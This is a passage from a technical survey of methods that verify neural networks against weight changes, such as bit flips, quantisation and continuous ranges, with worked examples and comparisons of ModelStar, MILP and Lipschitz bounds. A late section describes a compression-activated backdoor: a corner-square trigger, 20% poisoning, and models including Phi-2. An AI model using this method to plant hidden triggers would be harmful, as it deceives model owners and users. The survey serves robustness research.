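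The search can show that a network is not tolerant by finding a damaging set of flips, but failing to find one does not prove tolerance. The sphere constraint makes the problem non-convex, so the solver may stop at a poor solution even when a damaging set exists. The search also leaves out all other layers, and its limit on side effects excludes flips that damage many images at once. BFAVerifier's MILP avoids these problems by covering every parameter not yet proved safe and continuing until it has ruled out all attacks.

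For one input and flips only in the last layer, a verifier can use a much simpler exact method, which is not in these papers. The values that enter the last layer are known, and in two's complement each bit contributes a fixed amount to its weight. Each flip therefore changes the difference between two outputs by a known amount, whatever other flips occur. For each wrong class, the verifier sorts these amounts and adds the n largest to find the most harm that n flips can do. If the sum is too small to close the gap between the correct output and the wrong one for every wrong class, no set of n flips in the last layer can change the class. In the 4-bit network with the input (1, 1), the gap is 1/7, and only the five single flips in the earlier table change the difference by more than that. Bai and colleagues face a harder problem because they also have to preserve the classification of other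 images.

### Several attacked parameters

Zhang and colleagues leave attacks on several parameters to future work. The MILP needs only small changes to allow up to m of the δ variables to be 1, with at most one for each parameter. Every product is still a 0-or-1 variable times a bounded number, even if another flip has changed that number. But the first stage can no longer remove parameters one by one, since flips that are harmless alone may be harmful together. Without this step, if up to four bits per parameter may change, the 8-bit network with 109,700 parameters would need 17.8 million δ variables.

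SymPoly can handle two uncertain weights at once, but the same network has about 6 billion pairs of weights. On the two larger digit classifiers, the first stage took about 17 milliseconds per parameter at radius 2. At that speed, checking every pair for a single input region would take more than three years. A practical method would have to check large groups of pairs together, and how to choose these groups is an open problem.

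No later verifier seems to be designed for exact bit flips in several parameters. *ModelStar* (Zubair, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) instead verifies networks against infinite families of parameter changes, including changes in convolutional layers, and reports proofs for up to 60% more images than existing methods.

Continuous ranges of this kind can cover some attacks with many flips. If an attacker can flip only the two lowest bits of each weight, no weight moves by more than three quantisation steps, and a weight box of that size contains every combination of flips. A box that covers sign-bit flips would have to be so wide that a proof is unlikely to succeed.

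## How are outputs bounded when weights vary over continuous ranges?

Analog variation and rounding shift every weight in a layer slightly, so a verifier has to bound the outputs for infinitely many weight settings. BFAVerifier's first stage does this for one parameter at a time. The methods in this section let whole layers vary and differ mainly in how much information they keep about values that depend on the same weight.

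A small network makes the bounds easy to compare. Its only input is always 1, and

h = ReLU(w · 1),

g₁ = ReLU(h − 1.5), g₂ = ReLU(h − 2),

y₁ = g₁ + 0.3, y₂ = g₂.

The weight w is nominally 2 and can be anywhere from 1 to 3. All other parameters are fixed. The required class is 1, so each method tries to show that y₁ − y₂ is never negative. This is true because g₁ is at least as large as g₂ whatever w is. The exact minimum of y₁ − y₂ is 0.3.

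### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic gives every value in the network a lower and an upper limit. To add two intervals, it adds the lower limits and the upper limits. For a product it uses the rule

[a, b] · [c, d] = [min(ac, ad, bc, bd), max(ac, ad, bc, bd)],

and for a ReLU it applies the function to both limits. The whole calculation costs only a few times as much as running the network once.

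In the example, h lies in [1, 3], g₁ in [0, 1.5] and g₂ in [0, 1]. So y₁ is at least 0.3, y₂ is at most 1, and y₁ − y₂ is at least −0.7. The proof fails because the bound combines g₁ = 0, which occurs only when w is at most 1.5, with g₂ = 1, which occurs only when w is 3.

This loss accumulates with depth. Suppose one layer turns the values (a, b) into s = a + b and d = a − b, and the next layer computes (s + d)/2 and (s − d)/2. If all units are on, the two layers together return a and b. But if a and b can each vary by 0.1, the intervals for s and d allow each to vary by 0.2, and so do the intervals for the returned values. After ten such pairs of layers, interval arithmetic allows changes of about 102 in values that can actually change by only 0.1.

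Uncertain weights in later layers add to the width. If a value has midpoint m and tolerance r, and its weight is w with tolerance δ, the product can differ from wm by up to

|w|r + δ|m| + δr.

The term |w|r is the uncertainty carried over from earlier layers, δ|m| is the uncertainty this weight adds, and δr comes from the weight and its input changing together.

Because the rules treat weights and inputs alike, both can vary at once. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (2022) uses this during training. Each weight W ranges over W ± γ|W|, so larger weights get a larger tolerance. The training loss penalises a bound on how much the network's gradient with respect to its input can change.

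### Linear bounds and the certificate of 2020

Linear bounds, which BFAVerifier's first stage also uses, keep more information. In the example, the upper limit for g₂ is the straight line (h − 1)/2. For g₁, any line k(h − 1.5) with a slope k between 0 and 1 is a valid lower limit. DeepPoly's rule chooses k = 1 here, which gives

y₁ − y₂ ≥ (h − 1.5) − (h − 1)/2 + 0.3 = 0.5h − 0.7.

The smallest value is −0.2, at h = 1. This bound is tighter than −0.7 because both lines use the same h, but it still doesn't prove the property. With k = ½, the terms in h cancel and the bound is 0.05, which proves the property.

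*Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations* (Weng, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses linear bounds to certify a tolerance for one fixed input. No weight change within that tolerance makes the network misclassify the input. In the example, if w can range from 2 − ε to 2 + ε, the linear bound with k = 1 is 0.8 − ε, so the certified tolerance is 0.8. Interval arithmetic certifies only 0.4.

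According to Zubair and colleagues, the method covers fully connected ReLU networks. It can handle weights that vary in one layer or several, and each unit's incoming weights can have their own tolerance. Weng and colleagues also applied the certificate to quantisation. Networks were more accurate when quantisation took the certificate into account than when it did not.

The software library auto_LiRPA, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020, automatically computes linear bounds for almost any network, so they no longer have to be derived separately for each kind. It treats weights and inputs as nodes of the same computation graph, so in principle either can vary. auto_LiRPA's *Reproducing Our NeurIPS 2020 Paper* explains how to repeat the original experiments on verification and certified training.

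The library is still used as the basis of α,β-CROWN, which improves slopes such as k by gradient ascent. In the example, this would raise the bound from −0.2 to 0.05. The description of α,β-CROWN in the 2026 competition report by Ladner and colleagues lists many supported layers and activation functions but does not mention uncertain weights.

### Interval neural networks and exact bounds

An interval network has intervals as its weights and biases. Its output set for a given input consists of all the outputs that ordinary networks with parameters in those intervals can produce. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal introduced interval networks to simplify the verification of ordinary networks. They merge the units of a large network to form a smaller interval network whose output set contains every output of the original, so a proof for the smaller network also holds for the larger one.

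As described earlier, an MILP can encode an interval network exactly, because the uncertain weights drop out of the constraints. Suppose a unit receives non-negative values yᵢ through weights in [lᵢ, uᵢ] and has a bias in [b, b′]. Its total z can then be any number with

Σ lᵢyᵢ + b ≤ z ≤ Σ uᵢyᵢ + b′.

If z always lies between L < 0 and U > 0, a switch d that is 0 or 1 encodes the ReLU output v:

v ≥ 0, v ≥ z, v ≤ Ud, v ≤ z − L(1 − d).

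With d = 0 the unit is off and v = 0. With d = 1 it is on and v = z.

In the example, the MILP has the constraint 1 ≤ h ≤ 3 and one switch each for g₁ and g₂. Its minimum is 0.3, the exact value. If the switches can take fractional values, the problem becomes an ordinary linear program with minimum 0.05, so getting the exact value requires restricting the switches to on or off.

### Interval star sets

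Bondalakunta and Prabhakar looked for a faster method and extended star sets, which several verifiers use for ordinary networks. A star set consists of all points

c + α₁v₁ + … + α_m v_m,

where the centre c and the directions v₁, …, v_m are fixed vectors and the numbers α₁, …, α_m satisfy given linear constraints. A layer with known weights W and biases b turns a star set into another one exactly. The new centre is Wc + b, each new direction is Wvⱼ, and the constraints stay the same.

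In an interval star, the entries of the centre and the directions are intervals, and the α's, which describe the input's position in its region, are non-negative. At a layer with uncertain weights, the method uses interval arithmetic to compute the new centre and directions. At a ReLU, it splits the star into one part where the unit is on and another where it is off, so N units can produce up to 2ᴺ stars.

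The method therefore tracks how values depend on the input, but not how they depend on the weights. In the example, the input is a single point, so the star has no directions, and only the centre [1, 3] is left after the first layer. The totals of g₁ and g₂ become the separate intervals [−0.5, 1.5] and [−1, 1], with no record of how either total depends on the weights.

The splitting step then makes the bound worse because it only restricts the α's and leaves the intervals unchanged, although Bondalakunta and Prabhakar state that it is exact. Cutting [−1, 1] at 0 to get the part where the unit is on returns all of [−1, 1], including the negative values. The result is still sound, but the lower bound on y₁ − y₂ falls to −0.5 − 1 + 0.3 = −1.2, which is looser than the −0.7 from plain interval arithmetic.

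The method instead suits a region of inputs with very small weight changes. If the weights are exact, it is the same as ordinary star-based verification. Bondalakunta and Prabhakar tested it on three ACAS Xu networks, letting every weight and bias vary by 0.00001. Computing the output range took 36 to 114 seconds, compared with 321 to 595 seconds for the MILP.

They also tested random interval networks with two inputs. For 15 hidden layers of 15 units, the MILP took 0.3 seconds and interval stars took 1.3. For 20 layers of 20 units, the MILP solver wrongly reported that the problem had no finite optimum, while interval stars took 2.3 seconds. They attribute this error to large constants in the encoding. The limits L and U are such constants, and they grow quickly with depth if they are computed with interval arithmetic. The MILP computes the exact range and interval stars compute a larger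 one, but they do not report how much larger.

### ModelStar: one changed layer and one input

ModelStar, the method of Zubair and colleagues, uses the α's for the weight changes instead. Each αⱼ has a matrix Mⱼ that marks the weights it affects, so the changed weights are

W′ = W + α₁M₁ + … + α_m M_m,

with a lower and an upper limit for each αⱼ. If the input x to the layer is fixed, the layer's output before the ReLU is

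W′x + b = (Wx + b) + α₁M₁x + … + α_m M_m x.

The vectors Mⱼx are known and no two unknowns multiply each other, so the set of possible outputs is exactly a star set with centre Wx + b and directions Mⱼx. Uncertain biases add known directions in the same way.

In the example, w = 2 + α with α between −1 and 1. The totals of g₁ and g₂ are 0.5 + α and α, so the possible pairs form a line segment from (−0.5, −1) to (1.5, 1). Interval arithmetic replaces this segment with the whole rectangle around it.

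From here on, ModelStar uses existing methods for star sets. If a ReLU unit can be on or off, its output becomes a new variable with three linear constraints. For g₂ these are

g₂ ≥ 0, g₂ ≥ α, g₂ ≤ (1 + α)/2.

A linear program then finds that the smallest value of y₁ − y₂ is 0.05, at α = −0.5. The constraints allow g₂ to be 0.25 there, although it is really 0. The bound isn't exact, but it proves the property.

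| Method | Lower bound on y₁ − y₂ for w from 1 to 3 | Largest certified tolerance around w = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval star | −1.2 | 0.4 |
| Interval arithmetic | −0.7 | 0.4 |
| Linear bounds with k = 1 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| ModelStar | 0.05 | 1.1 |
| MILP | 0.3 (exact) | no limit |

ModelStar can also represent shared weights exactly, because one matrix Mⱼ can mark many connections. In the earlier example w·x₁ − w·x₂ with the input (1, 1), the direction is 1 − 1 = 0, so the star set contains only the true output, 0. For a convolutional layer, a convolution with Mⱼ replaces the matrix product.

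A large layer would need too many variables if each weight had its own. The first layer of a digit classifier in the experiments has 802,816 weights but only 1,024 units. In a fully connected layer, each weight affects just one unit. If every weight can vary by δ, each unit's total can independently move by up to

δ(|x₁| + |x₂| + … ),

where the xᵢ are the layer's inputs. One variable per unit is therefore enough, and the set is still exact. A convolutional weight affects many units at once, so merging variables in this way treats its uses as separate weights and loosens the bound.

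We can also use the formula for W′x + b to turn weight robustness into input robustness, though the paper does not mention this. We build a network that takes the α's as its input, computes the centre plus the weighted directions in its first layer, and continues with the rest of the original network. This new network is robust to changes in its input if and only if the original network's classification of x is robust to changes in its weights. A complete verifier such as α,β-CROWN could therefore decide weight robustness for x exactly, given enough time.

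### Changes in several layers or in the input

When a second layer varies too, its weight changes multiply the α's from the first. Suppose the weight from h to the unit g₂ is not exactly 1 but 1 + 0.1β, with β between −1 and 1. The product of this weight and h is

(1 + 0.1β)(2 + α) = 2 + α + 0.2β + 0.1αβ.

The last term is not linear, so ModelStar replaces αβ with a new variable γ that can be anywhere from −1 to 1, whatever α and β are. The computed range of the product is then 0.7 to 3.3, although its true range is 0.9 to 3.3. The lower bound on y₁ − y₂ drops from 0.05 to −0.25, while the true minimum is still 0.3.

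ModelStar merges all the new product variables into one per unit to keep the set small. If the incoming star has m variables and the layer has n units and q uncertain parameters, the result has at most m + n + q variables. An uncertain input creates the same kind of products, which ModelStar handles the same way.

For independent weights, the linear inequalities for interval networks give tighter bounds. The product p in the example satisfies 0.9h ≤ p ≤ 1.1h, which rules out every value below 0.9. Replacing γ with this constraint improves the bound on y₁ − y₂ from −0.25 to about −0.11. A star set can store such constraints, and each unit would need only one new variable and two inequalities for its total. Neither paper describes this combination of the two methods, which would not be exact for shared weights.

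### What ModelStar proved in tests

Zubair and colleagues state tolerances as a percentage of a layer's weight range, the difference between its largest and smallest weight. They let all the weights in a layer vary independently, and usually vary only one layer at a time.

Zubair and colleagues' main test used a digit classifier with hidden layers of 1,024, 512, 256, 256 and 256 units and 200 correctly classified MNIST images. When the first layer's weights varied by 0.03%, ModelStar proved that 189 images keep their class, compared with 52 for the 2020 certificate. The difference is 68.5 percentage points, slightly more than the "up to 60%" in the abstract, which also refers to percentage points. The original code for the 2020 method was not available, so they wrote their own version.

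*Weight Perturbation (ModelStar)*, from NNV, a MATLAB verification tool that now includes ModelStar, gives results for later layers of the same type of classifier, using 100 images. The comparison also includes a formula that bounds the margin, from *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021).

| Layer that varies | Tolerance | ModelStar | Linear bounds (2020) | Margin formula (2021) |
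|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 0.1% | 100 | 99 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0.2% | 69 | 13 | 0 |
| Fifth | 0.1% | 100 | 99 | 89 |
| Fifth | 0.2% | 92 | 41 | 12 |
| Output | 0.5% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Output | 1% | 83 | 83 | 83 |

All three methods agree on the output layer because no ReLU follows it. ModelStar's set is exact there, so for each of the other 17 images, some allowed weight change raises a wrong class's score to at least that of the right class. For the 31 unproved images in the fourth layer at 0.2%, the proof may have failed because the bounds are loose.

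Neither evaluation includes a linear-bound tool that optimises its slopes, as α,β-CROWN does, so these results do not show that star sets beat current linear-bound methods. In the example, a better slope gave linear bounds the same value as ModelStar.

The tolerances correspond to quantisation errors. Rounding to n bits moves a weight by at most about 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ of the range, which is 0.2% for 8 bits and 0.1% for 9 bits. In NNV's analysis, all 100 images keep their class if the owner stores the fourth or the fifth layer with 9 bits. Once the quantised weights are known, simply running the network on each image gives the same answer.

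Zubair and colleagues also tested changes in two layers at once. For some tolerances in the third and fourth layers, ModelStar proved that all 200 images kept their classification, while the 2020 certificate proved this for none of them. Both methods could only verify much smaller changes than when one layer varied.

On a convolutional digit classifier, ModelStar produced the first formal proofs for changes in convolutional layers, according to its developers. They tested only 20 images because the star sets in these layers require a lot of computation. All 20 kept their class for tolerances of 0.5% in the first convolutional layer and 0.2% in the second. For the next three layers, the limit fell to between 0.03% and 0.05%. The developers attribute the lower limits mainly to the merging of variables, which they used only in those three layers.

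The largest network tested was VGG19, an image classifier with 1,000 classes. Its first fully connected layer has about 103 million weights. When this layer's weights varied by 0.01%, ModelStar proved that the classification stayed the same for 15 of 20 images, and the 2020 certificate proved this for 8. At 1%, verification took an average of two hours per image on a machine with 64 cores and 512 GB of memory. The experiments did not vary the weights in VGG19's convolutional layers because of the time and memory this would need.

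Two further tests used aviation safety properties, one on a network from ACAS Xu and the other on a network that predicts the remaining life of aircraft components. On the ACAS Xu network, ModelStar generally allowed larger weight changes than the 2020 certificate did. However, the properties describe regions of inputs, and Zubair and colleagues checked only the midpoint of each.

### Solving the nonlinear problem directly

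An SMT solver decides whether a logical combination of constraints has a solution, and some SMT solvers accept products of unknowns. Murthy, Das and Islam (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks to Parameter Quantization*, used one called dReal. They define two kinds of robustness for nominal parameters θ:

- **Bounded change:** if each parameter moves by at most δ, the network's output, a confidence between 0 and 1, moves by at most ε.
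- **Same label:** the network has weight robustness for a weight box in which every tolerance is δ.

Each property can be local, covering one input, or global, covering every input in a box. The global version of the second property is very strict, because a small weight change usually relabels some inputs close to the decision boundary. Murthy and colleagues therefore also define a version that exempts inputs whose confidence is within σ of the boundary value, and they search for the smallest σ for which the property holds.

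To prove a property, the method uses dReal to search for parameters and an input that violate it. If dReal finds that none exist, the property holds. Otherwise, dReal guarantees only that the constraints have a solution after a small numerical relaxation, so a reported violation may only come close to violating the property. This resembles the earlier result that requiring a clear margin avoids the extra difficulty of exact ties. The method can handle shared weights and changes in every layer without loosening any bounds.

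This method is slow, and the largest networks in the paper have two inputs, three hidden units and one output. They predict an athlete's sex from height and weight. Some of the published values must be wrong. For both of these networks, the reported maximum change in confidence shrinks when the tolerance δ doubles from 0.005 to 0.01, in one case from 0.166 to 0.0825. The true maximum cannot shrink, because the larger tolerance allows every weight change that the smaller one does. The paper's conclusion that ReLU units are more robust than linear ones is based on one trained network of each kind.

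### How the methods compare

All the methods are sound if the computer's arithmetic is exact. They differ in what they allow to vary, whether they always reach a verdict, and the size of the networks researchers have tried them on.

| Method | What may vary | Complete? | Largest network tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear bounds (2020) | Fully connected layers, for one input | No | VGG19, one layer of 103 million weights |
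| MILP for interval networks | Independent weights and the input | Yes | ACAS Xu, 300 ReLU units |
| Interval stars | Independent weights and the input | No | 20 hidden layers of 50 units |
| ModelStar | Fully connected and convolutional layers, and the input | No | VGG19, one layer of 103 million weights |
| SMT with dReal | Any weights and the input | Except for near misses | 3 hidden units |

The sizes are not directly comparable. The VGG19 tests used one image and one changed layer at a time, while the ACAS Xu tests of the MILP and of interval stars let every parameter and the input vary, but by much smaller amounts.

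### Tools and benchmarks in 2026

*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes the version of NNV that includes ModelStar. The user chooses a layer and a tolerance, or marks individual weights, and NNV then checks one input at a time. It supports fully connected and two-dimensional convolutional layers, but does not yet handle the attention layers used in language models or rounding in fixed-point arithmetic. NNV's *Weight Perturbation Verification (ModelStar)* recommends checking the later, smaller layers or a selected subset of weights, because the computation required grows with the number of uncertain weights.

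In a comparison of 16 verification tools by Tumlin and colleagues, who develop NNV, it is the only one listed as supporting weight changes.

The 2026 verification competition doesn't seem to have tested tools on networks with uncertain weights. Ladner and colleagues list 30 scored benchmarks with 3,618 instances, and none appears to involve such weights. NNV came fifth, but on other kinds of problems.

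The construction described above turns a question about one changed layer and one input into an ordinary robustness problem that existing tools can read, so the competition's file formats are not the main obstacle. For changes in several layers, a benchmark could declare the uncertain weights as additional inputs, although the tools would then have to handle products of two inputs. Until such benchmarks exist, researchers have to compare their methods on networks they choose themselves, sometimes against their own versions of older methods.

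## What can margins and norms guarantee at low cost?

The methods in the previous section follow intervals, lines or sets of values through the whole network. A certificate that takes less computation needs only two numbers for each input: the margin, and an upper limit on how far an admissible change can shift the difference between two outputs. If the limit is below the margin, the class cannot change. The calculation takes one run of the network and a few norms, which measure the size of its weight matrices. However, it fails to certify many inputs whose class cannot change, especially in deep networks.

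### The bound for one changed layer

Suppose every weight in one layer can change by up to ε and all other parameters are exact. Let z be the values entering that layer and ‖z‖₁ the sum of their absolute values. The effect of the change then has a limit at each step:

1. Each total in the changed layer moves by at most ε‖z‖₁.
2. A ReLU never enlarges a difference.
3. A later hidden layer multiplies the largest movement by at most r, its largest row sum. To find r, add up the absolute incoming weights of each unit and take the largest result.
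4. The output layer multiplies it by at most ‖w_g − w_j‖₁, where w_g and w_j are the weights leading to the two outputs.

The difference y_g − y_j therefore shifts by at most

ε‖z‖₁ · r₁r₂⋯ · ‖w_g − w_j‖₁,

with one factor r for each hidden layer after the changed one. If the output layer itself changes, the limit is 2ε‖z‖₁, because one output can fall by ε‖z‖₁ while the other rises by as much.

The two-unit network from the first section has a margin of 1 at the input (2, 1). When its first layer changes, z is this input, so ‖z‖₁ = 3. The weights leading to the outputs are (1, 0) and (0, 2), and their difference, (1, −2), has ℓ₁ norm 3. The shift is therefore at most 9ε, and the class is safe for every ε up to 1/9. The bound is exact here, because lowering both weights into h₁ by 1/9 and raising both weights into h₂ by 1/9 makes the two outputs equal.

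Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021) proved this bound in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*. It is the margin formula from the earlier comparison with ModelStar.

### Why the product of norms becomes loose

Suppose we insert two layers after the hidden units. One doubles the first value and halves the second, and the other does the reverse. Together they return both values unchanged, but each has a largest row sum of 2, so the bound grows by a factor of 4. Ten such pairs multiply the bound by about a million, which lowers the certified tolerance from 1/9 to about 10⁻⁷, while the true tolerance is still 1/9. The product allows for a change that every layer amplifies as much as it can, which is impossible in this network.

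Part of the problem is that ReLU networks have no fixed scale. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's outputs the same but alters the norms. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*, show that this can make bounds based on ordinary distances between parameters arbitrarily loose. They quote an older bound for changes of up to ε in every layer. For L layers of width W with norms up to R, it limits the total movement of the outputs to

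(W‖x‖∞ + 1) · W · L² · R^(L−1) · ε,

where ‖x‖∞ is the largest absolute input value. With five layers, width 100, R = 2 and inputs up to 1, this is about four million times ε.

Their own bound multiplies the weights along each path from an input to an output, which cancels the rescaling. If no weight changes sign, the outputs move by at most the sum of the absolute changes in these products, times the larger of ‖x‖∞ and 1. In the two-unit network, the products are 1, 1, 2 and −2. Lowering the output weight from 2 to 1.9 changes the last two by 0.1 each, so at (2, 1) the bound is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, while the actual shift is 0.1. Since the bound is below the margin of 1, the class does not change.

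A large network has too many paths to list, but if the weights only shrink, as in pruning or rounding towards zero, the sum over paths equals the difference between two path norms. Each path norm takes one forward pass. Gonon and colleagues computed one in 15 milliseconds for a ResNet18. The result covers all inputs of bounded size, but the margin must still be computed for each input. The theorem covers convolutions, pooling and skip connections, but not attention layers.

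### A gap in the bound for several layers

Tsai and colleagues extend their formula to changes in all layers by adding up the error from each. This requires the largest values that can enter each layer when the earlier weights have changed too, which they compute by adding ε to every weight after the first layer. This doesn't always give the maximum, because raising one value lowers any unit it feeds through a negative weight.

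The published formula can give too small a bound when several layers change. Consider a network with input 1 and two units a and b, both with incoming weight 2. They feed c = ReLU(a − b), and both output weights are 0. If each weight can change by at most ε = 0.1, the formula gives an upper limit of 0.42 for c and 0.084 for the change in the difference between the outputs. But incoming weights of 2.1 and 1.9, followed by weights of 1.1 and −0.9, make c equal to 0.6. With output weights of 0.1 and −0.1, the outputs then differ by 0.12. The bound becomes valid if the formula uses the upper limits from interval arithmetic instead. The formula for a single changed layer does not have this problem.

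### The smallest change that produces a chosen output

Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, approach the question from the other side. Their Theorem 3.1 gives the smallest change in one layer that produces a chosen output, where size means the L₂ norm of all the weight changes. For a single input, the calculation has three steps:

1. Choose the target outputs.
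2. Work backwards through the later layers to find the totals in the changed layer that produce them. Let d be the difference from the present totals.
3. Change the weights by dzᵀ/‖z‖₂², which has size ‖d‖₂/‖z‖₂.

Step 3 gives the minimum because only the part of a weight change that lies along z affects this input. The theorem assumes that the later layers are locally invertible, so that step 2 has a solution. ReLU layers meet this condition only in special cases, for example when the relevant units stay on and the later weight matrices are invertible. Otherwise, a change found this way may still work but may not be the smallest.

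Theorem 4.1 provides a lower bound. Suppose L is a Lipschitz constant in the parameters, meaning that the outputs move by at most L times the size of the weight change. The class can then change only if

margin ≤ √2 · L · (size of the change).

The factor √2 covers the worst case, in which the right output falls and a wrong one rises by the same amount. The theorem holds for any architecture and for changes in several layers, provided L is valid for all the changes considered. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives the corresponding margin theorem for input changes.

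The two-unit network shows how the two theorems differ. At (2, 1) the outputs are 3 and 2, and a natural target is 2.5 for both. Reaching it by changing the first layer means moving the hidden values from 3 and 1 to 2.5 and 1.25, which requires a change of size 0.25. Making both outputs 2.8 requires only 0.2, so Theorem 3.1 is exact for the chosen outputs but does not give the smallest change that alters the class. For Theorem 4.1, the output layer stretches its input by at most 2 and the network's input has length √5, so L is 2√5. The certified size is 1/(√2 · 2√5), or about 0.158.

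| Changed layer | Certified by Theorem 4.1 | True smallest change to a tie | Theorem 3.1, target 2.5 and 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.158 | 0.200 | 0.250 |
| Output | 0.224 | 0.224 | 0.224 |

Evans and Tanner tested Theorem 3.1 on a five-layer network that sorts points in the plane into four classes. Its activation has a small positive slope for negative totals and is therefore invertible. For one input, the formula gave changes of size 0.104 to 0.421, depending on the layer, all of which changed the class. A gradient search found no smaller change that worked. It came closest in the fourth layer, with 0.110 against the formula's 0.104. A different target might still need a smaller change, as the first row of the table shows.

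### Can the Lipschitz constant be computed soundly?

If only one layer changes, a sound L is ‖z‖₂ times the spectral norms of the later layers. The spectral norm of a matrix is the most it can stretch a vector. Murray points out that the usual algorithm, power iteration, approaches this norm from below, so a certificate based on it may be false. Gram iteration approaches the norm from above. It repeatedly multiplies a matrix by its transpose and takes a root of the result's Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). For the output layer of the two-unit network, whose spectral norm is 2, the successive estimates are 2.236, 2.031 and 2.001. Murray's version also tracks its rounding errors and provably never underestimates the norm.

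This bound is much tighter for networks with small spectral norms. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) describes networks designed to have a known Lipschitz constant, so that a single forward pass is enough to certify an input against input changes. If every later layer has a spectral norm of at most 1, L for a changed layer is ‖z‖₂, so the same design can also give certificates against weight changes with little computation.

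When several layers change, L depends on how large the changes may be, and a sound L has to hold over the whole set of admissible changes. For example, if the output is w₁w₂ and both weights equal 1, the gradient has norm √2. A bound based on that gradient would limit the change in output to 2 when both weights increase by 1, but the output increases by 3, from 1 to 4.

For large networks, Evans and Tanner estimate the slope at the nominal parameters with about ten rounds of power iteration. This estimate can be too low because the slope may be steeper at other parameters and because power iteration approaches the true value from below. Their theorem is sound, but the thresholds they compute for these networks are estimates and don't guarantee that the classification stays the same.

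Another shortcut in the paper is valid only for linear networks. It multiplies all the later weight matrices together and takes the norm of the product, which can give a smaller bound than multiplying their separate norms. The paper claims that this bound holds for any activation that never enlarges differences, but ReLU is a counterexample. With weights (1, −1) followed by (1, 1), the product is 0, which implies that the output never changes, but the network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|.

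### Backdoors that appear after low-rank compression

Low-rank compression writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple terms, ordered by size, and drops the smallest ones. Evans and Tanner showed that an attacker can train a network whose backdoor works only after the network is compressed this way. Earlier attacks used pruning and quantisation in the same way.

They trained image classifiers normally, then poisoned 20% of the training images with a white square in one corner and trained for another 50 epochs. The loss rewarded correct answers from the full network, even on images with the square, and the attacker's class from the compressed network. They compressed only the final layer, which has one term for each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The table gives averages over five runs.

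| Classifier | Accuracy, all 10 terms | Accuracy, 8 terms | Attack success, all 10 terms | Attack success, 8 terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 83.5% | 81.9% | 10.4% | 95.4% |
| VGG16 | 85.9% | 85.1% | 10.1% | 96.2% |
| ResNet18 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% | 98.4% |
| MobileNetV2 | 92.4% | 91.6% | 10.3% | 98.1% |

One would expect a success rate of 10% if the square had no effect, because a tenth of the images belong to the target class. Control networks with an ordinary backdoor had success rates above 95% with or without compression. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, dropping 10 of the 200 terms raised the success rate from below 1% to at least 98% for all four architectures.

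Because the final layer is linear, we can calculate exactly how much dropping each term changes the margin. For one image with the square, the full network had a margin of 8.21 in favour of the correct class. The two smallest terms contributed 17.44 to this margin, so dropping them changed the class. For a clean image, they contributed only 4.35 of the 19.24 margin. The attack thus hides the correction for triggered images in the terms that compression removes.

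The results for language models are less clear. When Evans and Tanner compressed one layer in each block of Phi-2 from rank 2,560 to 2,000, attack success on a question-answering task rose from 14% to 99.5%. But accuracy on clean questions fell from 87.5% to 55%, which an owner would probably notice. For RoBERTa, the paper reports identical figures for low-rank compression and for pruning, so at least one set is probably a mistake.

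### Bracketing the true tolerance

A certificate gives a lower bound on the smallest damaging change, and a successful attack gives an upper bound. For the first layer of the two-unit network, the bounds are 0.158 and 0.25, and the true value is 0.2. Both bounds must be for the same input, layers and norm.

Evans and Tanner provide similar figures for one image and a ResNet18 with a backdoor that pruning activates. The margin was 2.55 and the estimated L about 564, so by Theorem 4.1 changes smaller than about 0.0032 should be safe. Pruning 10% of the weights, a change of size 0.0020, kept the class the same, but pruning 17%, a change of size 0.0914, did not. The smallest change that alters the class is therefore at most 0.0914 and, if the estimate of L is not below the true value, at least about 0.0032.

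These bounds differ by a factor of almost 30. Pruning 16% of the weights, a change of size 0.0726, also left the class intact, but this doesn't raise the lower bound, because a different change of the same size might be damaging. (The published size for 11% pruning must be wrong, since it is larger than the size for 12%.)

The upper bound depends on how good the attack is. In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) changed each weight of a ResNet-34 photograph classifier by up to 0.001. Random changes had almost no effect on its 72.5% accuracy, but changes in the direction of the gradient reduced it to 22.2%. In a space with millions of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so random tests greatly overestimate the tolerance.

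### Training against weight changes

Training can make damaging weight changes harder to find. Sun and colleagues added gradient-based weight changes to the training of a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10. Under an attack of L₂ size 0.2, accuracy was 87.9%, compared with 71.4% after normal training. Accuracy without an attack also rose, from 94.3% to 96.1%. But the test used the same kind of attack as the training, and a stronger attack might do more damage. The accuracies under attack are therefore only upper bounds on the worst-case accuracy and don't guarantee accuracy under untested weight changes.

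Tsai and colleagues instead added their margin bound and a penalty on the norms to the training loss. On handwritten digits, this roughly doubled the area under the curve of accuracy against attack size. They found that training on attacked weights alone was not effective. They measured accuracy under a gradient attack, not the share of images with a certificate. The loss covered changes in all layers, so it relied on the formula with the gap described above. Even a low loss on a training image does not certify that image.

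A proof requires a separate verification step after training. Xu and Singh (2025), in *Compression Aware Certified Training*, used adversarial weight changes during training to prepare networks for quantisation. They proved that the training loss covers the quantised network if the training finds the worst weight change exactly. In practice, a gradient search only approximates this change, so they ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on the quantised networks themselves.

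On CIFAR-10 with 8-bit weights, the verifier proved that 28.8% of test images were both correctly classified by Xu and Singh's network and robust to input changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. Before quantisation, the figure was 32.7%. A network trained only for input robustness had a higher figure before quantisation, 35.1%, but it fell to 1.1% afterwards. These proofs cover input changes for one particular quantised network, but not later faults in its weights.
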